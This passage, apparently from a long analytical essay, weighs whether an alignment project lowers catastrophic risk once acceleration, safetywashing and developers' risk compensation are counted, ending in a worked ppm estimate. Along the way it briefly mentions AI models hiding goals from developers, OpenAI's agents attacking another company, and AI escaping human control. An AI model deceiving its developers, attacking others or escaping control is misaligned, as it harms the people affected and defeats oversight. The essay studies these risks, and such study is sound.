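Christiano also thought that holding AI back has drawbacks that cancel most of the benefit. If developers hadn't made language models useful, the models would still have improved, and people would have underestimated them for longer. Once somebody noticed, investment would have jumped. People who study AI risk call this stored-up potential for sudden progress an *overhang*. Christiano would rather see the first AI that transforms society come from a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one, because spending can grow faster when it starts low. He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous and can study how those systems fail.

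It would be better, as a sceptic in the comments suggested, for everyone to notice the overhang and agree not to rush, but few people would plan on that. The field probably wouldn't catch up completely after a delay, because extra money can't instantly produce power stations, chip factories or experienced engineers. If it later made up three-quarters of the delay, a day of acceleration now would do a quarter of the harm it seems to.

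The harm from speeding up AI also depends on which week is lost. Christiano remarked that bringing the ChatGPT shock forward by a week wasn't a major loss, because so little was happening each week in 2018 to reduce the risk. This is correct if safety work follows capabilities, with people starting to work on a danger when they can see it. Everything after the shock then happens in the same order a week earlier, and the lost week is one from 2018. But however fast AI advances, students take the same number of years to graduate, and legislatures take about as long to pass a law. For that kind of preparation, the lost week is the last one before dangerous systems arrive, when thousands of people may be working on the problem.

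A lot of safety work seems to follow advances in capabilities. In 2026, for example, OpenAI tightened its controls only after its agents had attacked another company. But the yearly audits in Illinois will start in 2028 whatever AI systems can do by then. A day of acceleration therefore probably does more harm than losing a day of 2018 would have, and less than losing a day of the final year.

Christiano also compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. This is a good objection to making AI worse on purpose, but a weaker one to choosing a different research topic, since that doesn't make anything worse.

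### Safety that the market already pays for

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who once worked on quantum computing, thinks alignment researchers are worried about the wrong thing. In his 2025 essay, he argues that the basic danger of superintelligent AI is the power it gives to whoever or whatever uses it. There may be technologies that are cheap, easy to make and capable of killing most of humanity, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. Human scientists might take centuries to discover such a technology, or never discover it, but superintelligent AI might find it quickly.

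In Nielsen's view, training an AI to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help for long, because armies, some companies and some open-source groups will want versions without restrictions. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars on further training that made an openly available model far more helpful to somebody trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Nielsen thinks the protection has to come from outside the AI, for example from screening orders for synthetic DNA, because a deep understanding of nature can always serve both good and bad purposes.

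His economic argument is that alignment is *market-supplied safety*. Companies pay for it because customers want AI that does what they ask, so alignment research makes AI more profitable and brings it closer. Nobody has a similar reason to pay for protection against dangerous technologies in general, and there is too little of it. He grants that alignment researchers are reducing certain kinds of risk, but says their work will ultimately be counterproductive if the real problem is the power of AI.

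Nielsen also uses the word "overhang", but for nearly the opposite purpose. Christiano's overhang grows when people hold AI back, whereas Nielsen's, which consists of dangerous abilities nobody has noticed yet, grows when well-behaved AI spreads faster than society can defend itself.

#### The objection from loss of control

The obvious objection is that AI may escape human control, which is one of the main dangers. Nielsen doesn't deny this, but he treats loss of control as a special case of the vulnerable world, in which AI is the technology that ends humanity. He thinks that focusing on it makes people who find rogue AI implausible dismiss the whole risk, and draws those who take it seriously into alignment.

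But classifying loss of control as a special case doesn't make it less likely. Readers of the essay pointed out that AI systems wouldn't need a new superweapon if they ran enough of the world's robots and infrastructure, because they could stop supplying people with what they need. Another reader argued that people should coordinate AI's development if they can control it, but may have to stop if they can't. A controllable superintelligence might also help with the problem that worries Nielsen, for instance by recognising a dangerous line of research early and refusing to continue it. Nielsen would presumably answer that somebody else will build one that doesn't refuse. That's plausible, but his argument then depends on how quickly the unrestricted systems follow and how good the defences are by then.

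The researcher's estimate assumes that a quarter of the total risk comes from AI that deceives its developers. If Nielsen persuaded her that the share was a twentieth, her direct effect would fall from 20 ppm to 4 ppm. That would be a good reason to work on something else. But to conclude that her project does harm, she would still need to know how much it speeds up AI, which Nielsen does not estimate.

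Nielsen's economic point even suggests that the acceleration might be small. If companies are so keen to pay for alignment, they will hire somebody to develop most of the commercially useful methods within months, so one outside researcher changes little. The benefit she can claim then shrinks too. Nielsen's argument works better as advice about which topics to choose. Companies will develop methods that make an assistant more helpful whether or not she works on them. They have much less reason to develop a way of detecting goals that a model hides successfully, since customers can't complain about a fault they never see. If she worked on detection, she would have less competition and would speed up sales less, although companies might also be slower to adopt the result.

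#### What the 2026 essay adds

The later essay keeps the same view and explains that markets provide safety when customers suffer the harm quickly and can see its cause, as in aviation, where deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Markets fail to provide it when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Nielsen expects many of the harms of superintelligence to be like these.

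He compares aligning an AI with trying to make matches fire-safe. As of 2014, the United States spent over $300 billion a year on fire safety, on things like building materials, alarms and fire codes. The comparison is a good one, though it doesn't entirely favour his conclusion. Safety matches, which light only when struck on a prepared surface, presumably prevent many accidents, but they don't replace the fire brigade.

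Nielsen now calls powerful and stably aligned AI an "oxymoron". But he also says that nobody wants AI systems going rogue, and he keeps technical alignment as a subsidiary part of a larger goal, a civilisation that keeps supplying itself with enough safety. This position is easier to defend than the earlier essay's claim that alignment is counterproductive. He calls Christiano's defence of RLHF "thoughtful but unconvincing" but doesn't offer a competing estimate, so the number of days by which RLHF sped up AI is as unsettled as it was in 2023.

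### Measuring the safety gain against the capability gain

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that before a researcher publishes, she can measure how much her method improves the safety property she cares about and whether it also improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on standard tasks. They call an effect on general capabilities that comes with a safety improvement a *capabilities externality*. If the balance between safety and capabilities has improved, she has done something for safety that ordinary progress wouldn't have done. A more cautious researcher can look for methods that leave capabilities roughly unchanged.

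One way to do the calculation is to look at existing models and see how much the safety score usually rises with capability. If it rises by $b$ points for each point of capability, then

$$\text{gain beyond the trend} = \Delta S - b \, \Delta C$$

where $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$ are the changes in the safety score and the capability score. Suppose $b$ is 2, and her method adds 10 points of safety and 4 of capability. Ordinary progress would have brought 8 of those 10 points, so only 2 are a gain for safety in particular. A method that added 6 points of safety and nothing else would be better by this standard, even though its headline result looks worse.

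Hendrycks and Mazeika give truthfulness as an example. More knowledge makes a model more truthful, but that is ordinary progress in AI. Researchers who want to improve safety would do better to work on honesty, or on *calibration*, which means that 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right.

They also answer the argument that safety researchers must sometimes advance capabilities to study the dangers. They say that many safety problems don't require it and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. This is almost the reverse of Christiano's case for RLHF, which was that nobody could study the hard problems until someone had built the basic method. His admission that debate needed much larger models gives their view some support. But they were writing about research in general, and there may be exceptions where waiting for others would delay safety work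 by years.

The test has a serious gap because it measures capability rather than usefulness, which is what companies sell. A method that stops an agent from exceeding its instructions might not change the agent's scores in mathematics and coding. The method would then pass the test easily, but it would also make the agent much easier to sell to the bank.

#### How far safety scores follow capability

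Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, studied the problem by collecting scores on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks for 26 models trained for chat and 27 models without that training. From these they calculated one capability score per model, using the dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models. They then ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to look less safe.

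| What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers questions about long texts (used in research on human oversight) | 89% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Gives answers of the kind people prefer in conversation | 79% |
| Treats groups equally when making decisions | 33% |
| Expresses the right degree of confidence | 20% |
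| Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Avoids telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability. A developer can therefore train a bigger model and advertise its better score as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

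Small differences between measures can matter a lot. The *Brier score*, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. But this score combines the error in the model's confidence with a second quantity that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. When Ren and colleagues measured only the error in confidence, the correlation fell to 20%. A researcher who improved the Brier score might believe she was working on honesty when she was mostly making the model more accurate.

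The study compares finished models and finds that more capable ones score better on many safety tests. That doesn't show that work on safety makes models more capable, so it doesn't show that alignment research speeds up AI. The study's clearest lesson is that if a safety score rises whenever models get bigger, the improvement would have come anyway, and the researcher can't claim much of it as a direct effect. The results also hint that alignment research could speed up AI, because the easiest way to raise such a score is to build a more capable model.

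#### Newer measurements

The models in that study are now old, but later work has mostly had similar results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with rankings on other tests of the same property, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and tests of whether it refuses harmless ones were exceptions. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second. Desai and colleagues got similar results when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

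For AI agents, the answer depends heavily on the measure and on which models are in the sample. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which a model reads records of what agents did and judges which were unsafe. Overall accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge, but the ability to recognise harmless records correlated at only 0.16. In the first nine models they tried, the correlation for harmless records had been 0.85, so a researcher who checks her method on a handful of models could easily be misled.

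Tests of what agents choose to do show even less connection. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents use harmful tools, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. Ren and colleagues used the same site, under its earlier name Chatbot Arena, as one of their alignment benchmarks, yet people's votes predicted almost nothing about whether an agent would behave dangerously. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built around human rights in people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

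These results give the researcher with two years to spend a reason to choose a property that doesn't improve by itself as models grow. Her work is then less likely to duplicate ordinary progress or turn into capability research by accident. She still has to ask whether customers would pay for the property, since no benchmark measures that.

### Adding acceleration to the estimate

To turn time into risk, the researcher needs a value for delay. Suppose that a year's delay would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by one percentage point, which is what McAleese's guess about a year of alignment work implies. Then one day is worth

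$$\frac{0.01}{365} = 0.0000274$$

or 27.4 ppm. This is more than the whole direct effect of her project, so even a few hours matter.

She also needs to estimate how much time her project costs. Say that if developers adopt her method, it brings dangerous capabilities forward by five days, after allowing for others who would have found something similar. That is close to Christiano's guess about his own work, and probably high for a typical project. With a 5% chance of a usable result and a 40% chance of adoption, the expected acceleration is

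$$0.05 \times 0.4 \times 5 = 0.1 \text{ days}$$

and the cost is 0.1 × 27.4, or about 2.7 ppm. Her running total falls from 10 ppm to 7.3 ppm. She leaves out the 20% chance that nobody else would have found the method, because products can improve sooner even if somebody else was only a few months behind.

The value of delay is at least as uncertain as the five days. Delay is worth less if later spending makes up for it, or if a less careful developer uses the time to catch up. It could even be harmful if other dangerous technologies arrive before AI that could help control them.

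| Fall in risk from one year's delay | Cost of 0.1 day | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 5.5 ppm | 4.5 ppm |
| 1 percentage point | 2.7 ppm | 7.3 ppm |
| 0.5 percentage points | 1.4 ppm | 8.6 ppm |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.3 ppm | 9.7 ppm |
| None | 0 | 10 ppm |
| Risk rises by 0.5 percentage points | a gain of 1.4 ppm | 11.4 ppm |

With five days of acceleration, the project stays positive in every row, but a longer acceleration can make it negative. At one percentage point a year, an expected acceleration of about nine hours cancels the 10 ppm benefit, and the project reaches that point if an adopted method brings dangerous AI forward by 18 days instead of five. If the method had the effect that the commenter ascribed to RLHF, four to eight weeks, the harm would be 15 to 31 ppm, and the project would do more harm than good. Few alignment methods matter nearly as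 much to sales as RLHF did on that view. But a researcher who hopes that every AI company will use her method to improve its products should take this possibility seriously.

We can judge RLHF in the same way. If a year's delay is worth as much as a year of the whole field's alignment work, RLHF did more good than harm as long as it advanced alignment by more time than it took away by speeding up AI. It had to be worth a few days of the field's work on Christiano's guess, or one or two months on the commenter's. A few days seems easy to reach, but one or two months is harder because much of the follow-up research had to wait for larger models anyway.

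For some projects the acceleration term is a benefit. A test that uncovers hidden goals might lead a company to hold a model back, as OpenAI's tests did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If a year's delay is worth one percentage point, a test that delayed dangerous capabilities by an expected 0.05 days would add about 1.4 ppm to the project's total. But if the company only postpones the release and keeps training the next model, dangerous capabilities arrive when they would have anyway, and the term is zero.

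## When safer systems lead developers to take more risk

The acceleration term covers when dangerous capabilities arrive, but not how developers use them. If the researcher's method makes an AI agent more obedient, a company may let it work with less supervision. This would be an example of *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each unit of activity safer.

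Driving is the classic everyday case. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled most of the benefit. Some later studies found little or no such effect. The evidence is stronger for NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where going slightly faster can win a race. This response is easy to miss because drivers may need years to notice that their cars have become safer and change their habits. But it can't be entirely absent, since people would surely drive more carefully if every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest.

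A review by Hedlund in 2000 concluded that people respond to safety measures by taking more risk in some settings and not in others. According to the summary in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), their response depends on whether they can see the safety measure, how much they think it helps, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. AI developers seem to meet all four conditions. They know which methods they use, they measure the improvement, they earn more from more capable products, and they decide what to release. But nearly all the research on risk compensation concerns injury and health, where the people who take the risk usually suffer much of the harm, whereas a catastrophe caused by an AI company would harm everyone else as well as the company.

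To separate the two effects, let $P(x, s)$ be the probability of catastrophe when a developer deploys capability $x$ with safety knowledge $s$. A new method raises safety knowledge from $s_0$ to $s_1$, and the developer responds by moving from $x_0$ to $x_1$. The total change in risk is

$$\Delta P = \underbrace{P(x_0, s_1) - P(x_0, s_0)}_{\text{direct fall}} + \underbrace{P(x_1, s_1) - P(x_0, s_1)}_{\text{rise from extra capability}}$$

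If developers' extra risk-taking raises the probability of catastrophe by 30% as much as a safety method lowers it, compensation is 30% and the method keeps 70% of its benefit. If compensation exceeds 100%, the method makes a catastrophe more likely.

### A toy model

Suppose the risk is

$$P = 0.01 \times \frac{x^2}{s}$$

so doubling capability quadruples the risk, and doubling safety knowledge halves it. The developer gets a benefit $B(x)$ from what it deploys and would lose 50 units in a catastrophe. It therefore chooses $x$ to maximise

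$$B(x) - 50P = B(x) - 0.5 \times \frac{x^2}{s}$$

The developer adds capability until the extra expected loss from a little more would equal the extra benefit, which happens when $B'(x) = x/s$. In each case below, the developer starts at $s = 1$ with $x = 1$ and a risk of 1%, and then safety knowledge doubles.

**If capability can't rise**, $x$ stays at 1 and the risk falls to 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.5%. This is roughly the situation of a developer that has reached a legal limit or was already deploying the most capable system it could build.

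**The benefit is $\ln x$.** Each doubling of capability is worth the same amount, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. Since $B'(x) = 1/x$, the developer chooses $x^2 = s$, and capability rises to about 1.41. The risk is 0.01 × 2/2, or 1%, as before. It would stay there however much safety improved, because $x^2$ and $s$ always cancel. This might describe a market in which customers pay less for each successive improvement in models.

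**The benefit is $x$.** Each unit of capability is worth as much as the last, so $B'(x) = 1$ and the developer chooses $x = s$. Capability doubles, and the risk rises to 0.01 × 4/2, or 2%. This case is closer to a military contest, or to a market where a bigger lead keeps bringing in more customers.

| Developer's benefit | Capability after $s$ doubles | Risk | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability can't rise | 1 | 0.5% | 0% |
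| $\ln x$ | 1.41 | 1% | 100% |
| $x$ | 2 | 2% | 300% |

In the last case, the developer's benefit minus its expected loss rises from 0.5 to 1, so the developer would judge the research a great success. But the rest of the world faces twice the risk and might not share in the extra benefit.

Even a modest increase in deployed capability would partly compensate for the gain in safety. If the developer responded to the doubling of $s$ by deploying 14% more capability, the risk would be 0.65% instead of 0.5%, which is compensation of 30%.

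The risk also depends on how much the developer thinks safety knowledge has improved. Suppose it has doubled but the developer thinks it has quadrupled. With a benefit of $\ln x$, the developer doubles capability, and the true risk rises to 2% instead of staying at 1%. If the developer hasn't noticed the improvement, it leaves capability unchanged and the risk falls to 0.5%. A researcher who oversells her method can therefore do harm even if the method works.

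In this model, making the developer care more about a catastrophe is a better way to reduce risk than improving its safety techniques. If strict liability raised the developer's loss in a catastrophe from 50 to 100 units and $s$ stayed at 1, the risk would fall to 0.5% with a benefit of $\ln x$ and to 0.25% with a benefit of $x$.

### Why the first safety gains can be the worst

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum reaches a similar result for a single developer by a different method. The developer chooses its capability, $C$, to maximize its chance of surviving times the value of surviving. Suppose the chance is $e^{-C/S}$, where $S$ is safety work, and the value is $C + k$, where $k$ is how much better life without advanced AI is than a catastrophe. The best choice is then $C = S - k$, or $C = 0$ if $S$ is below $k$.

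With $k = 1$ and $S = 1$, the developer deploys nothing and everyone is safe. If outside researchers raise $S$ to 2, the developer deploys one unit of capability and the chance of survival drops to 61%. At $S = 4$, it deploys three units and the chance is 47%. The first round of safety work lowers the chance of survival the most because it turns a system too risky to deploy into one barely worth the risk.

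Aviation went through something like this phase. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so very few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made flying popular enough that many people died. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little reason to take more risk in response, since doing so would have made journeys only slightly shorter or tickets slightly cheaper.

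So compensation should be strongest when fear of an accident keeps developers from deploying much more capable systems. A commenter on the essay doubted that AI developers were holding back much, or ever would. If they aren't, safety work makes their systems safer without leading them to take more risk. That was a good reply when companies released nearly everything they built, but it is weaker now that OpenAI has shelved a finished model over its behaviour. According to the essay, compensation is likely to matter more as AI systems come to offer enormous benefits along with large risks.

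*AI Safety* (2024) raises the concern that a safety measure might postpone an AI system's first serious failure until the system is powerful enough to do far more damage, much as chalk lets a climber get higher before falling. The argument works if a failure is bound to come and the measure only delays it. The researcher hopes to prevent some failures altogether, and she can also use the delay to prepare. But she should take the concern seriously if her method stops small failures and is likely to break down on more capable systems.

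### How competition changes the result

Competition gives developers another reason to use safety gains to build more capable systems. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models companies that can build a more capable system if they accept a higher chance of disaster. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at each level of performance, so every company can push performance further, and each worries that its rivals will do so first. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, describes a scenario in which everyone adopts the breakthrough and AI systems are just as risky a few years later.

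Safety improvements still reduce risk if companies are already near a *performance boundary*, where improving performance further would be prohibitively expensive, because they can't easily trade the extra safety for performance. If companies are still short of the boundary, a small breakthrough may achieve nothing, while a larger one brings them up to it and starts to reduce the risk. In this model, small safety improvements are therefore most reliably useful when companies are reckless, which is awkward for people who do technical work and also urge companies to be careful.

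Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement is very unlikely to raise total risk in practice. In its model, this happens only if the improvement works equally well at all levels of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The forum essay also needs strong assumptions to get this outcome. Safety work has to help at every level of capability, and the developer must always be able to gain more by deploying more, which the essay calls unrealistic. According to the essay, compensation is likely to be partial in most real cases, because extra capability has limited value and people take time to react. Neither model gives a number the researcher could use for AI.

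States may behave differently from companies. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two rival states that can deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. They find that if the rivals aren't yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer will lead the states to take more risk, which will weaken or reverse the benefit.

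A hypothetical case shows how safety research could increase risk. A government can deploy a cautious version of an AI weapon with a 2% risk of disaster, or a more powerful version with a 10% risk. It would accept a risk of up to 8% for the more powerful version, so it chooses the cautious one. Then researchers cut the risk of the powerful version to 7%. The government switches, and the risk rises from 2% to 7%. If the government had been hostile enough towards its rival to deploy the powerful version from the start, the same research would have lowered the risk from 10% to 7%.

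Stafford and his co-authors also find that the gap between rivals affects the risk. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is only a little behind will cut corners to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. The number of competitors may matter too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety towards speed.

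#### When firms stop, and when they slow down

Two recent economic models describe how far competing firms will go when a disaster would end all their profits. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms advances until it decides to stop for good. A firm weighs the proportional gain in profit from going further against the chance of losing everything. If another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3%, it accepts up to a 3% chance of disaster that month.

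If alignment research halves the risk at every level of technology, the firm continues past its old stopping point until the monthly risk again equals the monthly gain in profit. If that gain is still 3%, the monthly risk returns fully to its old level. If the gain has shrunk to 2% because customers have less use for further improvements, the firm stops at a lower monthly risk than before. Competition doesn't make firms stop earlier, since the leading firm always goes at least as far as a monopolist would.

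*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published in September by the same economists, presents a model in which firms can pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. The firms can race, or they can *pace*, which means holding capabilities back to the level safety research has reached. They race when the risk from running ahead is low and pace when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

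For a constant risk, the two firms together earn more by pacing than by racing forever if

$$\text{yearly risk} > (1 - g) \times \text{yearly growth in profits when both race}$$

where $g$ is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Say profits grow by 10% a year in a race and safety research moves at half speed. Pacing is then better if running ahead carries a yearly risk above 5%. At 6% the firms would prefer to pace. If a new method cuts the risk to 4%, they would prefer to race. But a discovery that speeds up safety research, so that $g$ is 0.8 instead of 0.5, lowers the threshold to 2%. Pacing then pays even at a risk of 4%, because the firms can move faster without leaving safety behind.

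This distinction helps in choosing projects. A patch that makes it less dangerous to run ahead of safety research might encourage a race. A better way of testing alignment methods could speed up every later safety project, so that firms lose less by slowing down. Still, in the model, firms may race even if safety research nearly keeps up with their top speed. Firms also find it harder to stay at the pace of safety research if they can hide their progress from each other.

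The kind of safety a method provides also matters because computing power tends to get cheaper. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Suppose safety and performance respond equally strongly to extra computing power. Cheaper computing power then makes equally matched developers less safe if a 1% rise in performance reduces safety by more than 1%, and safer if it reduces safety by less. A method that still works on larger models is therefore worth more than one that gives today's models the same improvement and then stops helping.

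### What a developer does with a limited safety budget

Developers also put money, time and computing power into safety, and a better method can change how they use these resources. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If the developer cares about the same dangers as the researcher, it will choose the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost.

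Suppose a company is willing to make its AI agents 10% less useful for the sake of safety, and its monitoring system does so by slowing them down. The researcher then finds a way to get the same protection with only a 4% loss. If the company is still willing to accept a 10% loss, it can add further precautions, and the risk falls. If it is satisfied with the protection it already has, it will let the agents run faster instead, and the risk stays the same. This second outcome doesn't require any company to deploy a more powerful model. Economists would call it *crowding out*, because the new method replaces precautions that the company would have taken anyway.

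Redwood Research warns that the budget model fails when a company spends on safety mainly to satisfy somebody else. Regulators may require a particular safeguard, or employees may be angry about a less important risk. The company then chooses whatever reassures them at the lowest cost, and how much danger a method removes may have little effect on the choice. A researcher who expects a company to adopt her method under such pressure should ask whether outsiders can check that the company has applied it properly.

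### Racing leaves less time for safety research

Extra risk-taking by one company can also reduce the value of other people's safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against a race between countries to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of thinking. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers who would have had a year to study the most capable model before a more dangerous one replaced it have only six months. Competition may also shift people and computing power from safety to making models more capable.

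They add that a lot of safety research helps only if somebody can act on it. A test may show that a model is too dangerous to release, but it won't prevent harm if the developer feels unable to wait. The same is true of methods that can only control AI up to a certain level of capability.

Supporters of racing reply with Christiano's point that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and add that more capable AI can do some of the research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument has some merit. If automated researchers can do a year of human work in a month, six months at each stage might be plenty for the problems they are good at, but laws and treaties would still take as long as before.

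### Whether AI developers really compensate

There is very little direct evidence on how much developers respond to safer systems by taking more risk. Measuring this would require knowing what a company would have released without a particular safety method, and companies rarely say. Capability and safety techniques have improved together for years, so the fact that companies now deploy both stronger safeguards and stronger models doesn't show that one caused the other. RLHF may have made some companies comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have held back, but nobody has shown how much difference it made.

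The decisions of 2026 offer indirect evidence of risk compensation. OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra if a better alignment method had been available, and the company's proposed limits on AI would rise with confidence in alignment, which would make risk compensation official policy. This needn't be bad, because if the limits rise only when the risk has really fallen, the public gets more capable AI at the same level of danger. But the policy would deliberately trade much of the safety gain for more capability.

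An experiment with ordinary people produced different results. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development and advanced one step, or unsafe development and advanced one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they increased the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

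The experiment detected no increase in safe play when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%. People who adjust their behaviour to the danger should have played more safely at the higher risk. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and they also tended towards it when they fell behind. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned to test these last two patterns, so those findings are less certain than the comparison between risk levels.

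If AI companies behave like these players, they pay more attention to each other than to the risk. They would then take little extra risk in response to a safety method, so it would keep most of its benefit, but they would also be slow to react to new dangers. AI companies may well behave differently, since the players weren't AI developers and a setback affected only the person who had taken the risk. The experiment also compared groups for whom development was more or less dangerous, so it didn't test how players would respond to a new safety technique introduced halfway through.

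Better evidence wouldn't be very hard to collect. Evaluators working inside a company could ask which models or features it is holding back, and what would have to improve before it released them. A year later, they could check whether those improvements had arrived and what the company had done. Even a dozen such cases would be more informative than another theoretical model.

### Adding compensation to the estimate

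For now the researcher has to guess. She assumes compensation of 30%, which allows for developers that would release more if they could do so safely, as well as for those already deploying nearly everything they have. She applies it to the 10 ppm of her direct effect that remained after the allowance for political catastrophes, since that is the part that comes from safer systems. Compensation removes

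$$0.3 \times 10 = 3 \text{ ppm}$$

and her running total falls from 7.3 to 4.3 ppm.

A small increase in risk-taking by developers is enough to produce compensation of 30%. She assumed earlier that her method, if developers adopt it, would lower the total risk from 10% to 9.5%. With 30% compensation, the risk would fall only to 9.65%. If risk grows with the square of capability, as in the toy model, this would happen if developers deployed systems just 0.8% more capable than they otherwise would have. An increase of 2.6% would cancel the benefit completely.

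| Compensation | Loss from the 10 ppm | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.3 ppm |
| 30% | 3 ppm | 4.3 ppm |
| 73% | 7.3 ppm | 0 |
| 100% | 10 ppm | −2.7 ppm |
| 200% | 20 ppm | −12.7 ppm |

The last row is roughly what the toy model predicts for a small safety improvement when the developer's benefit is $x$. A 1% increase in safety knowledge lowers the risk by 1%, but the developer also deploys 1% more capability, which raises the risk by 2%. (The 300% figure was for a doubling of safety knowledge.) At 100%, the project does harm even though the developer's risk is back where it started, because the damage from acceleration and misuse remains.

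She has to avoid counting the same harm twice. The acceleration term already includes the harm from dangerous capabilities arriving earlier because her method made AI more profitable. Compensation should include only the additional risk that developers take with the capabilities they have at the time, for example by giving an agent control of more systems or removing a human check.

Her choice of project can also change the percentage. A method that makes already widespread systems safer leaves developers less room to respond by taking more risk than one that makes a frightening new system just safe enough to sell. A test that reveals a hidden danger may even make them more cautious. If her method works, she should publish its failures as prominently as its successes, because a developer that overestimates the method will take more risk than it justifies.

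## Adding up the effects and deciding

Every term of the invented example now has a number, and together they come to

$$10 - 1 + 1 - 2.7 - 3 = 4.3 \text{ ppm}$$

The 10 is the direct effect after the allowance for political catastrophes. Misuse subtracts 1 ppm, the chance of improving a decision adds 1, acceleration subtracts 2.7, and extra risk-taking by developers subtracts 3, which leaves 4.3 ppm. If the catastrophe is human extinction, 4.3 ppm of eight billion people is about 34,000 lives in expectation. On these numbers, the researcher should spend her two years on the project unless she has a better use for the time.

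It wouldn't take much to change that. She assumed that the project would bring dangerous capabilities forward by 0.1 day in expectation. If the right figure is 0.5 day, acceleration costs 13.7 ppm and the total becomes

$$10 - 1 + 1 - 13.7 - 3 = -6.7 \text{ ppm}$$

The project breaks even at about 0.26 day, or six hours, in expectation. There is a 2% chance that she produces a usable method and developers adopt it, so this is equivalent to about 13 days if both happen. Christiano guessed a few days for RLHF and the commenter guessed four to eight weeks, so two people could agree on everything else in the calculation and still disagree about whether she should start.

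The direct effect is about as uncertain. Its range of 5 to 80 ppm gives totals from −1 to 25 ppm, even if the other estimates don't change.

### What each camp would change

People who disagree about alignment research would change different inputs:

| What someone believes | Input they change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work never improves a political decision | Policy term falls from 1 ppm to 0 | 3.3 ppm |
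| People will probably lose their influence even if AI is aligned | $s$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.1 ppm |
| Politics will mostly cope | $s$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 8.5 ppm |
| Deceptive AI is only a small part of the danger | Its share of the risk falls from a quarter to a twentieth | −1.3 ppm |
| Delay doesn't make AI any safer | A year's delay is worth nothing | 7 ppm |
| Alignment methods sell products | Acceleration after adoption rises from 5 days to 4–8 weeks | −8 to −24 ppm |
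| Developers turn all extra safety into extra capability | Compensation rises from 30% to 100% | −2.7 ppm |

The objection that one project hardly changes politics matters least. Even if it is completely correct, it removes only 1 ppm and the total stays positive. The total could fall far more if politics will fail however well the technology works, or if companies will use the method to sell more AI.

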